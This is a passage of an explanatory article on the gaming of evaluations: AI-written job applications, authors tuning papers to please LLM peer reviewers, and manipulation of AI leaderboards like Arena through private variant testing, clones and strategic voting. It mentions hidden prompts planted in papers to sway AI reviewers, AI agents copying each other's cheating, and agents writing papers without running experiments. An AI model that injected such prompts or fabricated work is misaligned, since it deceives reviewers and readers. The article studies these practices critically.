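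In the range of 4 to 9%, the lower figure is the increase in evaluators' uncertainty, and the upper figure is the increase in their squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in small errors. The ordinary average of the squared errors rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. Even without ChatGPT, the evaluators had little accuracy to lose, because answering 50% every time would have given a lower average, 0.25. Confident, correct answers fell from 22% to 19% of all answers, and confident, wrong answers fell from 17% to 16%.

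Evaluators also said they would pay 6 to 9% more for extra evidence, such as a background check or market research, when the writer had used ChatGPT. That is only about $2 more per pitch, and they weren't spending their own money. In a follow-up survey, interviews were the most popular alternative for judging job applicants.

Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, by contrast, ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than novices'. Evaluators' squared errors for this group fell on the logarithmic scale, but their uncertainty didn't clearly fall. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts who knew the English terms used in their field could get more out of ChatGPT. This fits the earlier point that a boost to scores can improve a ranking if the best candidates gain the most.

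### When better writing helped workers and employers

A much larger experiment found that help with writing got more people hired, with no sign that employers regretted hiring them. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT. A randomly chosen half could use software that suggested corrections to the spelling, grammar and style of their résumés but didn't write whole passages.

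The software reduced errors by about 5%. Among the 194,700 people with approved profiles and some text in their résumés, it raised the chance of getting a job in the first month by 8%, from 3.1% to 3.3%. The workers hired in that group also earned 10% more per hour, although the group as a whole hadn't asked for higher wages when applying.

Employers privately rated workers who had been offered the software 8.56 out of 10 on average and the others 8.63, a difference well within chance. They were about as likely to rehire workers from either group. If clumsy writing had been a useful warning sign, employers who no longer saw it should have been disappointed more often. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers recognise the abilities a worker already has, and is not itself a signal of ability.

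The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Only about 7% of the workers hired in the group with the software wouldn't have been hired without it. If those extra workers had been one standard deviation worse (2.4 points out of 10), the group's average rating would have fallen by less than 0.2 points, and the study could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.5 or more. A simulation by Wiles and colleagues that focused on the extra hires suggests that a shortfall of 2.4 points is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

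Their result is compatible with those from Freelancer.com because the two kinds of help are different. Correcting a résumé makes the information already in it easier to read. A worker also writes the résumé once and uses it for many applications, so it was never evidence of effort on a particular job. On Freelancer.com, employers rewarded job-specific effort, which generative AI can imitate. The 8% advantage was also measured when many competitors had no help, so the experiment can't show how much of it would remain if everyone used the software.

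### Who loses when employers turn to track records?

A track record is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers can't start building one until they get a first job. Galdin and Silbert's model implies that even before ChatGPT, a newcomer had to charge about $87 less than a similar worker with a strong reputation to be equally attractive to employers. A letter one standard deviation better was worth about $26, enough to close nearly a third of that gap. Since ChatGPT's release, letters have become less valuable and reputation more valuable. In the later part of their data, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the site.

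Good newcomers have the most to lose, because a strong letter was one of the few ways they could stand out. Weak newcomers may gain, since a generic letter no longer counts against them as much. Across all workers in the simulation, able people with high costs lost the most. Their hiring fell by 24% because they could neither prove their ability nor compete on price.

The harm could be greater in other markets. Cui and colleagues point out that Freelancer.com gives employers unusually detailed information about past work, which first-time job seekers and university applicants often can't provide. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that evaluators might rely on demographic characteristics instead, as some US employers did after reforms stopped them from asking about criminal records early in hiring.

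Interviews would give newcomers another way to prove themselves, but employers can't interview everyone. The average job in the data used by Cui and colleagues attracted 51 applications, and employers started relying more on reputation when deciding whom to interview.

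## Can authors tune papers to please AI reviewers?

Before a scientific conference or journal accepts a paper, other researchers review it and usually score it. Some reviewers now have an LLM write all or part of the review, so authors can benefit from tailoring their papers to the LLM. In several experiments in 2026, revisions that added no new research raised LLM reviewers' scores. The most effective method raised them by an average of 1.2 points out of ten. None of the experiments tested whether human experts would also score the revised papers higher.

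### How AI enters peer review

The large AI conferences have different rules on AI in reviewing. In the first phase of its 2026 conference, AAAI supplemented the two human reviews with an AI-generated one that contained no ratings or recommendations, according to its instructions to reviewers. AAAI lets human reviewers use tools to improve a review's wording but not to generate its content.

In 2026, ICML's *LLM Policy* let authors insist on reviewers who used no LLM or accept reviewers who used one to understand the paper and polish the review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that 506 reviewers broke rules they had agreed to, and that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, as a penalty.

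ICLR permits reviewers limited help from LLMs with writing. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers to disclose that help and to submit their own original assessment along with their exchanges with the LLM. In 2026, NeurIPS set up an experiment that randomly assigns consenting reviewers to no LLM, an LLM with little guidance, or an LLM with structured guidance.

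AI-written reviews are already common. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used labels from an AI-text detector that classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share may differ. Unlike AAAI's official AI reviews, these reviews included scores.

Such reviews may affect which papers are accepted. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 in which papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. But reviewers' AI use had to be inferred from the text of their reviews, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) points out that studies of this kind can't isolate the LLM's effect.

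In July 2025, *Nature* reported that scientists were hiding messages in their papers to get favourable AI reviews. Conferences have since banned the practice. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR treats hidden prompts as collusion and that ICML's penalties can extend to an author's other submissions. Conferences can search files for hidden text, but they would struggle to stop authors from writing more persuasive abstracts.

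### Revising the presentation but not the science

Four experiments tested that subtler approach. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) let an LLM revise each paper's abstract, introduction and discussion over several rounds, but not its data, figures, equations or results. Li and colleagues changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested repeated revision on the largest sample. Baumann and colleagues had an LLM rewrite each paper once, after reading an AI review of it.

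| Edits | Papers | AI reviewers | Effect on AI scores | Human judgement of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the evidence, up to 8 rounds | Over 500 unpublished papers | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5-mini | +1.21 out of 10 on average; 75.1% gained at least a point | Whether content changed, for 30 papers |
| Abstract only | 80 rejected papers | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 Mini | Significant rise for about 38% | None |
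| Cosmetic edits, 10 rounds | 984 conference submissions | Qwen3.6-35B | 36% rose, 22% fell | None |
| One full rewrite | 60 ICLR submissions | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.45 out of 10 on average | None |

The 36% in the third row overstates the effect of editing, because AI scores vary from one run to the next. When Hatzel and colleagues had the same model score unedited papers again, 27% of the scores rose and 28% fell. Cosmetic editing therefore had a real but small effect, adding about 9 percentage points to the share that rose and taking about 6 from the share that fell.

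Li and colleagues report average gains of 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT, but these averages include only the papers whose scores rose significantly. If the other papers gained nothing, the averages for all 80 would be about 0.5 and 0.3, close to the 0.45 that Baumann and colleagues found. The 38% is also based on the best of three kinds of rewriting for each paper. With three attempts at a 5% significance test, up to 15% of papers could pass by luck.

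Journal papers were harder to tune. When Li and colleagues rewrote the abstracts of 20 *Nature Communications* papers, scores rose significantly for four with Gemini and one with GPT. These papers were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the LLM read.

The larger gain that Yang and colleagues found probably comes from using the AI reviewer's feedback to choose between versions. After each round, their system kept a revision only if the reviews improved, and it aimed the next edits at the remaining criticisms. On a subset of papers, this raised scores by 1.53 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.02 with Sonnet 4.5. Repeated revision with a fixed set of tactics, without checking that each version did better, raised them by 0.90 and 0.55, and a single rewrite raised them by 0.33 and 0.25. Hatzel and colleagues didn't check each version either,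 which may be why ten rounds achieved so little.

Keeping the best-scoring version also favours lucky scores, as in the earlier example of hiring the top scorer among 100 applicants. Here, luck should add only about 0.2 points to the best of eight versions, because repeated reviews of the same paper had an average standard deviation of at most 0.28 points and each score was the mean of three reviews.

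An author usually doesn't know which LLM a reviewer will use. When Yang and colleagues tuned papers for one model and had another review them, scores rose by an average of 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 when the models matched. The gains ranged from 0.13 to 1.93 depending on the pair. If a fifth of a conference's reviews come from AI and tuning raises each of those scores by 0.88, a paper's average score rises by about 0.2 points. That could decide a borderline case but would rarely get a paper accepted if the human reviewers disliked it.

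### What the AI reviewers rewarded

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, polishing the wording helped less often than repositioning the paper against earlier research. A version good enough to keep came out of 28% of polishing rounds, compared with 49% of repositioning rounds and 31% of all rounds. The AI reviewers described the paper's strengths more favourably after 86% of rounds, but they criticised its weaknesses more harshly after 32%.

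In one case, an AI reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and criticized it for using only two datasets. The revised version used the same two datasets but called them "complementary data regimes". The reviewer repeated the phrase as praise and softened its criticism. After this and other edits, the paper's score rose to 6.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the detailed marks. After a successful rewrite of the abstract, marks for soundness and contribution rose more than marks for presentation, although the experiments were the same. They also found that rewritten abstracts were no more fluent than the originals. That evidence is weaker because they measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and predictable text isn't necessarily clear.

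Tuning has limits. Yang and colleagues found that scores levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper's weakness was a concrete gap in its experiments. Hatzel and colleagues tried letting the editing model fabricate results, but this had less effect than cosmetic edits. They suspect that the changes made papers inconsistent, or that the model's safeguards kept it from inventing much. Fabricating a whole paper may be more effective. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents wrote papers without running any experiments, and LLM review systems accepted up to 82% of them.

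### When is clearer writing an improvement?

Reviewers are supposed to judge clarity, among other things, so a paper that becomes easier to follow deserves a better mark for presentation. It may also deserve a better mark for soundness if the reviewer missed a good argument in the first version. The revision is gaming only to the extent that it raises the score above what the work merits.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same edit can be honest or misleading, depending on whether the new framing matches the science. One tactic on their list tones down exaggerated claims, which helps every reader. Another deletes the authors' admissions that their experiments were insufficient, which hides something readers need to know.

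Yang and colleagues may also have counted some improvements as gaming. In the case of the two datasets, the AI review had included a complaint that the paper didn't analyse how much computation its method needed. The revision added this analysis to the discussion, and the complaint disappeared. If the analysis was correct, the revision fixed the problem, though they call the change manipulation.

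However, the study's check by human readers suggests that some revisions changed more than the presentation. Three people compared the original and revised versions of 30 papers without knowing which was which. By the study's own threshold, only 20 papers kept the same scientific content. On a scale where 2 means unchanged, the experimental set-up scored 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. The AI reviewers may therefore have rewarded bolder claims as well as better framing.

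These readers compared the versions' content but didn't say which was the better paper. Li and colleagues assumed that experts would see no change in merit, because only the abstract was different. But one of their three methods deliberately strengthens the paper's claims, and an expert might mark the paper down for that. Baumann and colleagues found that the rewriting added hedging, emphasis and some interpretations that the results didn't support. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which people review both versions. Experts' scores alone wouldn't settle the question, because framing can sway people too, so the study would also have to test whether the experts had understood the paper better or had merely believed larger claims.

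The author's purpose also doesn't determine whether a revision counts as gaming. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes a Google AI tool that gave authors feedback before the ICML 2026 deadline. Reviewers never saw this feedback. An author who used it to correct a faulty proof, only to get a higher score, would still have improved the paper.

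### Why it matters that AI reviewers agree

Human reviewers often disagree. In the data used by Hatzel and colleagues, two people's scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.26. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

AI reviews also resembled each other more than human reviews did. Baumann and colleagues measured the similarity of reviews on a scale where 1 means nearly identical in content and language. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 when AI wrote them and 0.81 when people did. Reviews of different papers averaged 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.47 for people, partly because the model kept asking the same generic questions. The difference was much smaller among real ICLR reviews, where those labelled fully AI-generated averaged 0.486 and the rest averaged 0.467.

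Conferences ask several people to review each paper so that their errors partly cancel out. If three reviewers' errors are independent and each have a variance of 1, the error in their average score has a variance of 0.33. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.67. If a tactic adds a point to every AI reviewer's score, the added points don't cancel out. The average rises by a quarter of a point if one of four reviews comes from AI, and by a full point if all four do.

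AI scores also predict the conference's decision less accurately than human scores do. Among 8,015 ICLR papers with both kinds of review, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time. For AI scores, the figure was 71%. This doesn't prove that human reviewers judged quality better, because the decision-makers had seen the scores and may have trusted the human ones more.

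### If every author tuned their paper

No experiment has measured what authors gain when all submissions are tuned. The four studies compare each paper's score with its own earlier score, and the AI reviewers score each paper separately, so raising one paper's score doesn't lower another's. At a conference with limited places, papers compete on rank, so if every author tuned their paper, the average gain in rank would be zero.

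The original order would return only if every paper gained about the same, but the evidence suggests that weaker papers gain more. Li and colleagues found that scores rose significantly for more than half the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, by at least 1.25 points on average. Fewer than 30% of borderline papers rose significantly, by about 0.75 points on average. If the other papers in both groups gained nothing, tuning would narrow the gap between the groups' average scores by at least 0.4 points.

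Part of that narrowing could be chance, because papers with unluckily low first scores tend to do better when scored again. But Hatzel and colleagues found a similar difference between papers that people had rejected and papers they had accepted, which chance in the AI scores can't easily explain. After cosmetic editing, scores rose for 42% of the rejected papers and fell for 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of the accepted ones. If weak papers catch up while the evaluator's errors stay the same size, the ranking becomes less accurate even when everyone uses the same tool.

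Authors with more money might also gain more. Li and colleagues spent about $1 on each conference paper. When they spent about 17 times as much on one paper, its score rose by roughly another point. That is very little evidence, but if the effect holds more widely, unequal budgets would be another reason for the papers' ranking not to recover.

Baumann and colleagues came closest to testing universal tuning when they rewrote all 60 papers in their experiment. The average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529. The exact figures are uncertain because the study reports 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers can form only 1,770. They didn't check whether the AI reviewers ranked the rewritten papers less accurately.

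### When reviewers adapt as well

Reviewers may also change their behaviour as more authors write for AI. Liu and colleagues model this with two populations, authors and reviewers. Authors choose between exploratory research, which is harder and less certain to win recognition, and acceptance-oriented research, which they design to please reviewers. Reviewers choose between careful review and quick review based on signs of merit that are easy to check. People and AI systems can do either kind of work.

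The model assumes that practices spread when they bring greater benefits to those who use them. An author's chance of acceptance depends only on the kind of paper and the kind of review, not on what other authors submit. Quick review saves more effort when the workload is heavy, and acceptance-oriented papers add to the workload, either because there are more of them or because they take longer to check.

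In the main example, acceptance is worth 1 to an author. An acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1 to produce and an exploratory paper costs 0.2.

| Type of paper | Accepted under careful review | Accepted under quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory | 65% | 45% |

Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work and y the share of reviews that are quick. Each group's gain from taking the easier option is

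- for authors, −0.1 + 0.4y
- for reviewers, −0.2 + 0.4x.

Authors prefer acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews are quick, and reviewers prefer quick review once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. Exploration and careful review reinforce each other when both shares are below these thresholds, as do acceptance-oriented work and quick review when both are above. If only one threshold has been passed, the outcome depends on where the two groups start and how fast each adapts. More generally, both outcomes are stable when each group does worse by taking the easier option if nobody in the other group does so, and better if everyone does.

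A stable state isn't necessarily a bad one. The acceptance-oriented state produces less scientific value if

The acceptance rate of acceptance-oriented papers under quick review, multiplied by their average value, is lower than the acceptance rate of exploratory papers under careful review, multiplied by their average value.

Suppose an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6. If 65% of papers are accepted whichever kind everyone writes, the value per submission is 0.65 when all papers are exploratory and 0.39 when all are acceptance-oriented. Yet authors are better off when everyone writes acceptance-oriented papers, with an average net gain of 0.55 instead of 0.45, because those papers take less work to produce. Unlike the people gaming the system in the earlier prisoner's dilemmas, these authors have no reason to want everyone to stop.

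The loss depends on the assumed values. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2, the same change in behaviour would raise the value per submission to 0.78. Liu and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration. The experiments on tuned papers make it plausible that AI reviews favour acceptance-oriented work, but they don't show that such work makes reviewers less careful. Without that effect on reviewers, both starting points Liu and colleagues tested led back to careful review.

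Limiting acceptances makes the combination of careful review and exploratory work harder to sustain. When Liu and colleagues capped acceptances at 30% of submissions, a community that started with mostly careful review kept it, but about a quarter of its authors still did acceptance-oriented work. Those papers take less effort, which matters more when acceptance is less likely. Faster production has a stronger effect. An author who can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time one exploratory paper takes has a net gain of 0.70 under careful review, compared with 0.45 for exploration, so the combination is no longer stable.

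In the model, small reforms fail once quick review has taken over. The conference would have to guarantee careful review for more than 75% of papers, or pay reviewers enough to outweigh the effort that quick review saves them. The payment can be temporary. When the model started with 80% of authors and reviewers taking the easier option, a large enough payment eventually moved the community to a point where careful review and exploration kept spreading without it. When the payment stopped too early, the community went back to quick review.

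## How are the rankings of AI models gamed?

An author who tries several versions of a paper on an AI reviewer and keeps the highest-scoring one gains a little from luck. AI developers can do the same with models on public leaderboards, where the leading models' scores are so close that a little luck can move a model up several places. Unlike the AI agents that copied each other's cheating, the models here only answer questions, and it is the developers and some of the voters who act strategically.

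### How votes become a ranking

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A simple average of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model the score that best explains all the votes together. If A and B have scores of S(A) and S(B), the probability that A wins a vote is

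1 / (1 + 10^((S(B) − S(A))/400)).

Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

Each model's score has a sampling error because the model gets a limited number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so it is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 3.5 after 10,000. These errors are large compared with the gaps between adjacent models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of 3 points per place.

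### Testing many variants and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers anonymously tested many variants of a model on Arena and published only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 10 private variants that Google tested between January and March 2025 and 27 that Meta tested in the same period, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. The researchers found none from academic labs.

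Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each variant's score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant's score will be about 15 points too high on average, enough to move it up around five places near the top of the ranking. The table shows how this gain depends on the number of variants and votes.

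| Equal variants tested | 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6 | +4 | +2 |
| 10 | +15 | +10 | +5 |
| 27 | +20 | +13 | +7 |
| 50 | +23 | +14 | +8 |

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

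Arena replied to the paper that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, since identical models with errors of this size would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer can benefit from noise by publishing only the higher score.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. One passage of the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from twenty. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 in the table, so it is the more believable figure for the effect of luck.

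When the variants differ in quality, testing also helps the developer find a better one. If their true scores vary as much as the sampling errors do, the highest-scoring of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. Whether such optimisation counts as improvement or gaming depends on how well a quick vote between two answers reflects what people need from a model.

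Meta's Llama 4 entry on the Arena leaderboard was an experimental version of a model called Maverick, customised to appeal to voters, and it differed from the version people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and announced that it was adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

Testing also gives developers prompts from Arena's users, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data. In an experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts judged by an LLM, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that an LLM's verdicts on a fixed set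 of prompts are weak evidence of how its human users would vote. Even so, a large gain on one test and small gains elsewhere are what one would expect from training for that test.

Arena denies favouring large companies. It says any developer can test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025. Most of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

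### Entering the same model several times

A developer can also profit from luck without any private testing, by openly entering several copies of a model and advertising whichever ranks highest. Suppose n developers have equally good models. If one enters k copies and the others enter one each, its chance of coming first is

k / (k + n − 1).

With ten developers, entering a second copy of a model raises a developer's chance of winning from 10% to 18%, and entering ten copies raises it to 53%. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. A new entrant also changes the other models' scores by giving them a new opponent, but the researchers prove that this change becomes small when there are many models and votes. Cloning therefore benefits any developer with a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning.

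In a simulation of new votes that treated Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality, adding a single clone raised some models by seven or eight places on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations. Those leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. The highest-ranked models gained almost nothing because they had little room to rise.

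Suppose every developer enters ten clones and the total number of votes stays the same. Each clone gets a tenth of the votes that a single model would have received, so its sampling error grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from 10 points to 32. Every developer's best clone now scores about 49 points too high on average. Nobody gains an advantage, but the ranking gets noisier because the best clones' scores vary around that inflated average by about 19 points. If one developer's model is truly 20 points better than another's, the chance that the leaderboard puts them in the wrong order rises from 8% to about 22%.

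The incentive to clone also grows as more developers do it, whereas inserting praise in résumés seemed to lose its effect as more candidates did it. A developer gains about 15 points from having ten clones when no one else does. Once all the others have ten, a developer who enters a single model gives up about 49 points, because the cloning has made luck more important.

### A ranking that resists clones

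Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models. The leaderboard calculates scores from the votes as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two clones, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1,052 and Y scores 1,069, the leaderboard lowers Y to 1,052. If X scores 1,069 and Y scores 1,052, both scores stand. The developer's best score is always X's, so entering Y doesn't provide a second chance at a higher score. This works even if the leaderboard's operators don't know that the models are clones, which would be hard to check when developers keep their models secret.

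The researchers prove that with enough models and votes, a developer can gain only a negligible amount by entering anything other than one copy of each model, whatever ranking the developer submits. If the developers rank their models correctly, the method also never increases the largest error in the scores. In simulations of six leaderboards, clones brought almost no gain on average, though a few models still rose by about two places. The final ranking was closer to the true one than under Arena's method, usually even when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

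However, developers may have reasons to misreport how their own models rank. Suppose a company has a strong closed model that has no chance of topping the overall leaderboard, and a slightly weaker open model that could lead the open models. Ranking the closed model first is honest, but if that model then got an unlucky score, the open model's leaderboard position would fall too. The company may therefore rank the open model first. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this motive, but the resulting rankings can contradict each other. Another version of the correction ignores the developer's ranking wherever the votes are already clear.

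The guarantee also assumes that all models are submitted at the same time. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter one clone, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one scored well.

### Gaming by voters

Companies and their supporters can also manipulate the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to do this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

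| Tactic | What the manipulator adds | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, calculating the best choice each time | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic voting, using a simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 votes on favourable prompts | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

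A voter can game the rankings by choosing the favoured model whenever it appears and otherwise choosing the worse answer, which can lower a rival's ranking. The answers are anonymous, so the voter has to work out which models wrote them. Researchers could do this with more than 80% precision for open models and about 40 to 50% for closed ones.

Strategic nomination raises a model's rank by adding other models that it beats more often than its rivals do. When every pair of models has the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry ranking orders models by their total wins. Suppose A wins 50% of its votes against 50 opponents and B wins 52%, so B is ahead. Someone then adds ten copies of a model that A beats 90% of the time and B beats 60% of the time. A's overall win rate rises to 57% and B's to 53%, so A overtakes B, though neither has changed. This works because real preferences don't fit on a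 single scale. If they did, the better model would do better against every opponent.

In strategic prompting, a manipulator asks questions that suit one model, such as ones in a language it handles unusually well, and can then vote sincerely. One model rose from 33rd to 18th after researchers added votes on Hungarian prompts.

The 45-place rise is an extreme case. Only nine models rose more than ten places when the researchers combined nomination and prompting, compared with 23 under the more careful kind of strategic voting. Even moving up two or three places took up to 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so smaller leaderboards are more exposed. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000 votes. The researchers didn't try any of this on live rankings, where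 filters might catch some of the votes.

One defence against strategic nomination gives more weight to wins by strong models. When tested, it cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but the average possible rise went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

### Rewarding style and length

More votes reduce sampling error, but they don't help if voters consistently prefer something other than quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes by users of Compar:IA, a French leaderboard. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. On Arena's scale, that would be worth about 30 points, twice the gain from publishing the best of ten equal variants. The study can't show that the bold text caused the wins, since answers with more of it may have differed in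 other ways.

Many other leaderboards use an LLM judge instead of human voters, and LLM judges can have stronger preferences of this kind. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLMs pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each judge's bias score is the share of pairs in which it chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose.

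| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting could improve an answer by making it easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73 to 97% of those pairs. The human sample is very small, and the AI judges are all from 2025 or earlier. The length test padded answers with detail that added no new facts, so preferring the longer answer was a mistake. When the longer answer was more complete, all five AI judges usually preferred it.

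Making the judge reason step by step before choosing reduced style bias more than any other method, but did not eliminate it. The bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No method reduced length bias across all the models. A method that added marking criteria and showed the answers in both orders raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58% to 69.5%, but its style bias rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often and still reward formatting. Training a model to score well with such a judge also risks reducing the model's true quality, as can happen when a reward model is overoptimised.

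Another approach is to adjust the scores and leave the votes unchanged. An analyst adds terms for length, formatting or position to the Bradley-Terry formula, estimates how much each affects the votes, and ranks the models with those effects removed. In *What Wins a Vote?*, the adjusted and original scores had a correlation of 0.985, so the overall order hardly changed. But the scores of 87 of the 116 models changed by a statistically significant amount, and some models that used heavy formatting fell.

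Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, made a similar adjustment to GPT-4's votes on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 18% higher odds of winning. Models from the judge's own family had about 51% higher odds, but the paper gives no margin of error for this figure, and it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 favoured OpenAI's models or they were simply better. The adjustment changed the order of roughly one pair of models in ten.

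These adjustments can also go too far. If a model's answers are longer because they explain more, part of the effect of length is quality, and removing the whole effect penalises the model for being helpful. The higher agreement between two rankings also can't show which is right, because neither study had an independent measure of quality.

### What leaderboards have changed since 2025

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant tested, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants before release, and Arena still shares those results privately.

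Arena has reduced the effect of luck on scores after release. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until the model collects enough new votes. Suppose a variant's score was 15 points too high after 1,200 votes. If Arena pools the old and new votes, the error falls to about 6 points after another 2,000 votes and below 2 points after 10,000. Counting only new votes would remove this error immediately. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to wait for 2,000 new votes when a developer had tested more than ten variants. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously but doesn't specify how many new votes are needed.

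Under the policy, a developer that gets an early score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the model again. This rule addresses the problem with Llama 4 more directly than a limit on variants would. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

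Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several changes to how Arena filters and weights votes. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. It also began giving less weight to matches between models that appear often. In September 2025, it started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. These measures make crude vote manipulation harder, but someone who votes honestly on carefully chosen prompts could still get past them.

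In May 2026, Arena began correcting for two biases it had found in votes from a new source, conversations that start with one model and then switch to comparing two. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

Arena has also started to rank models partly by what happens while people use them. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files a model produces or ask it to try again. These signals are also proxies. One of them, the steerability score, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge.

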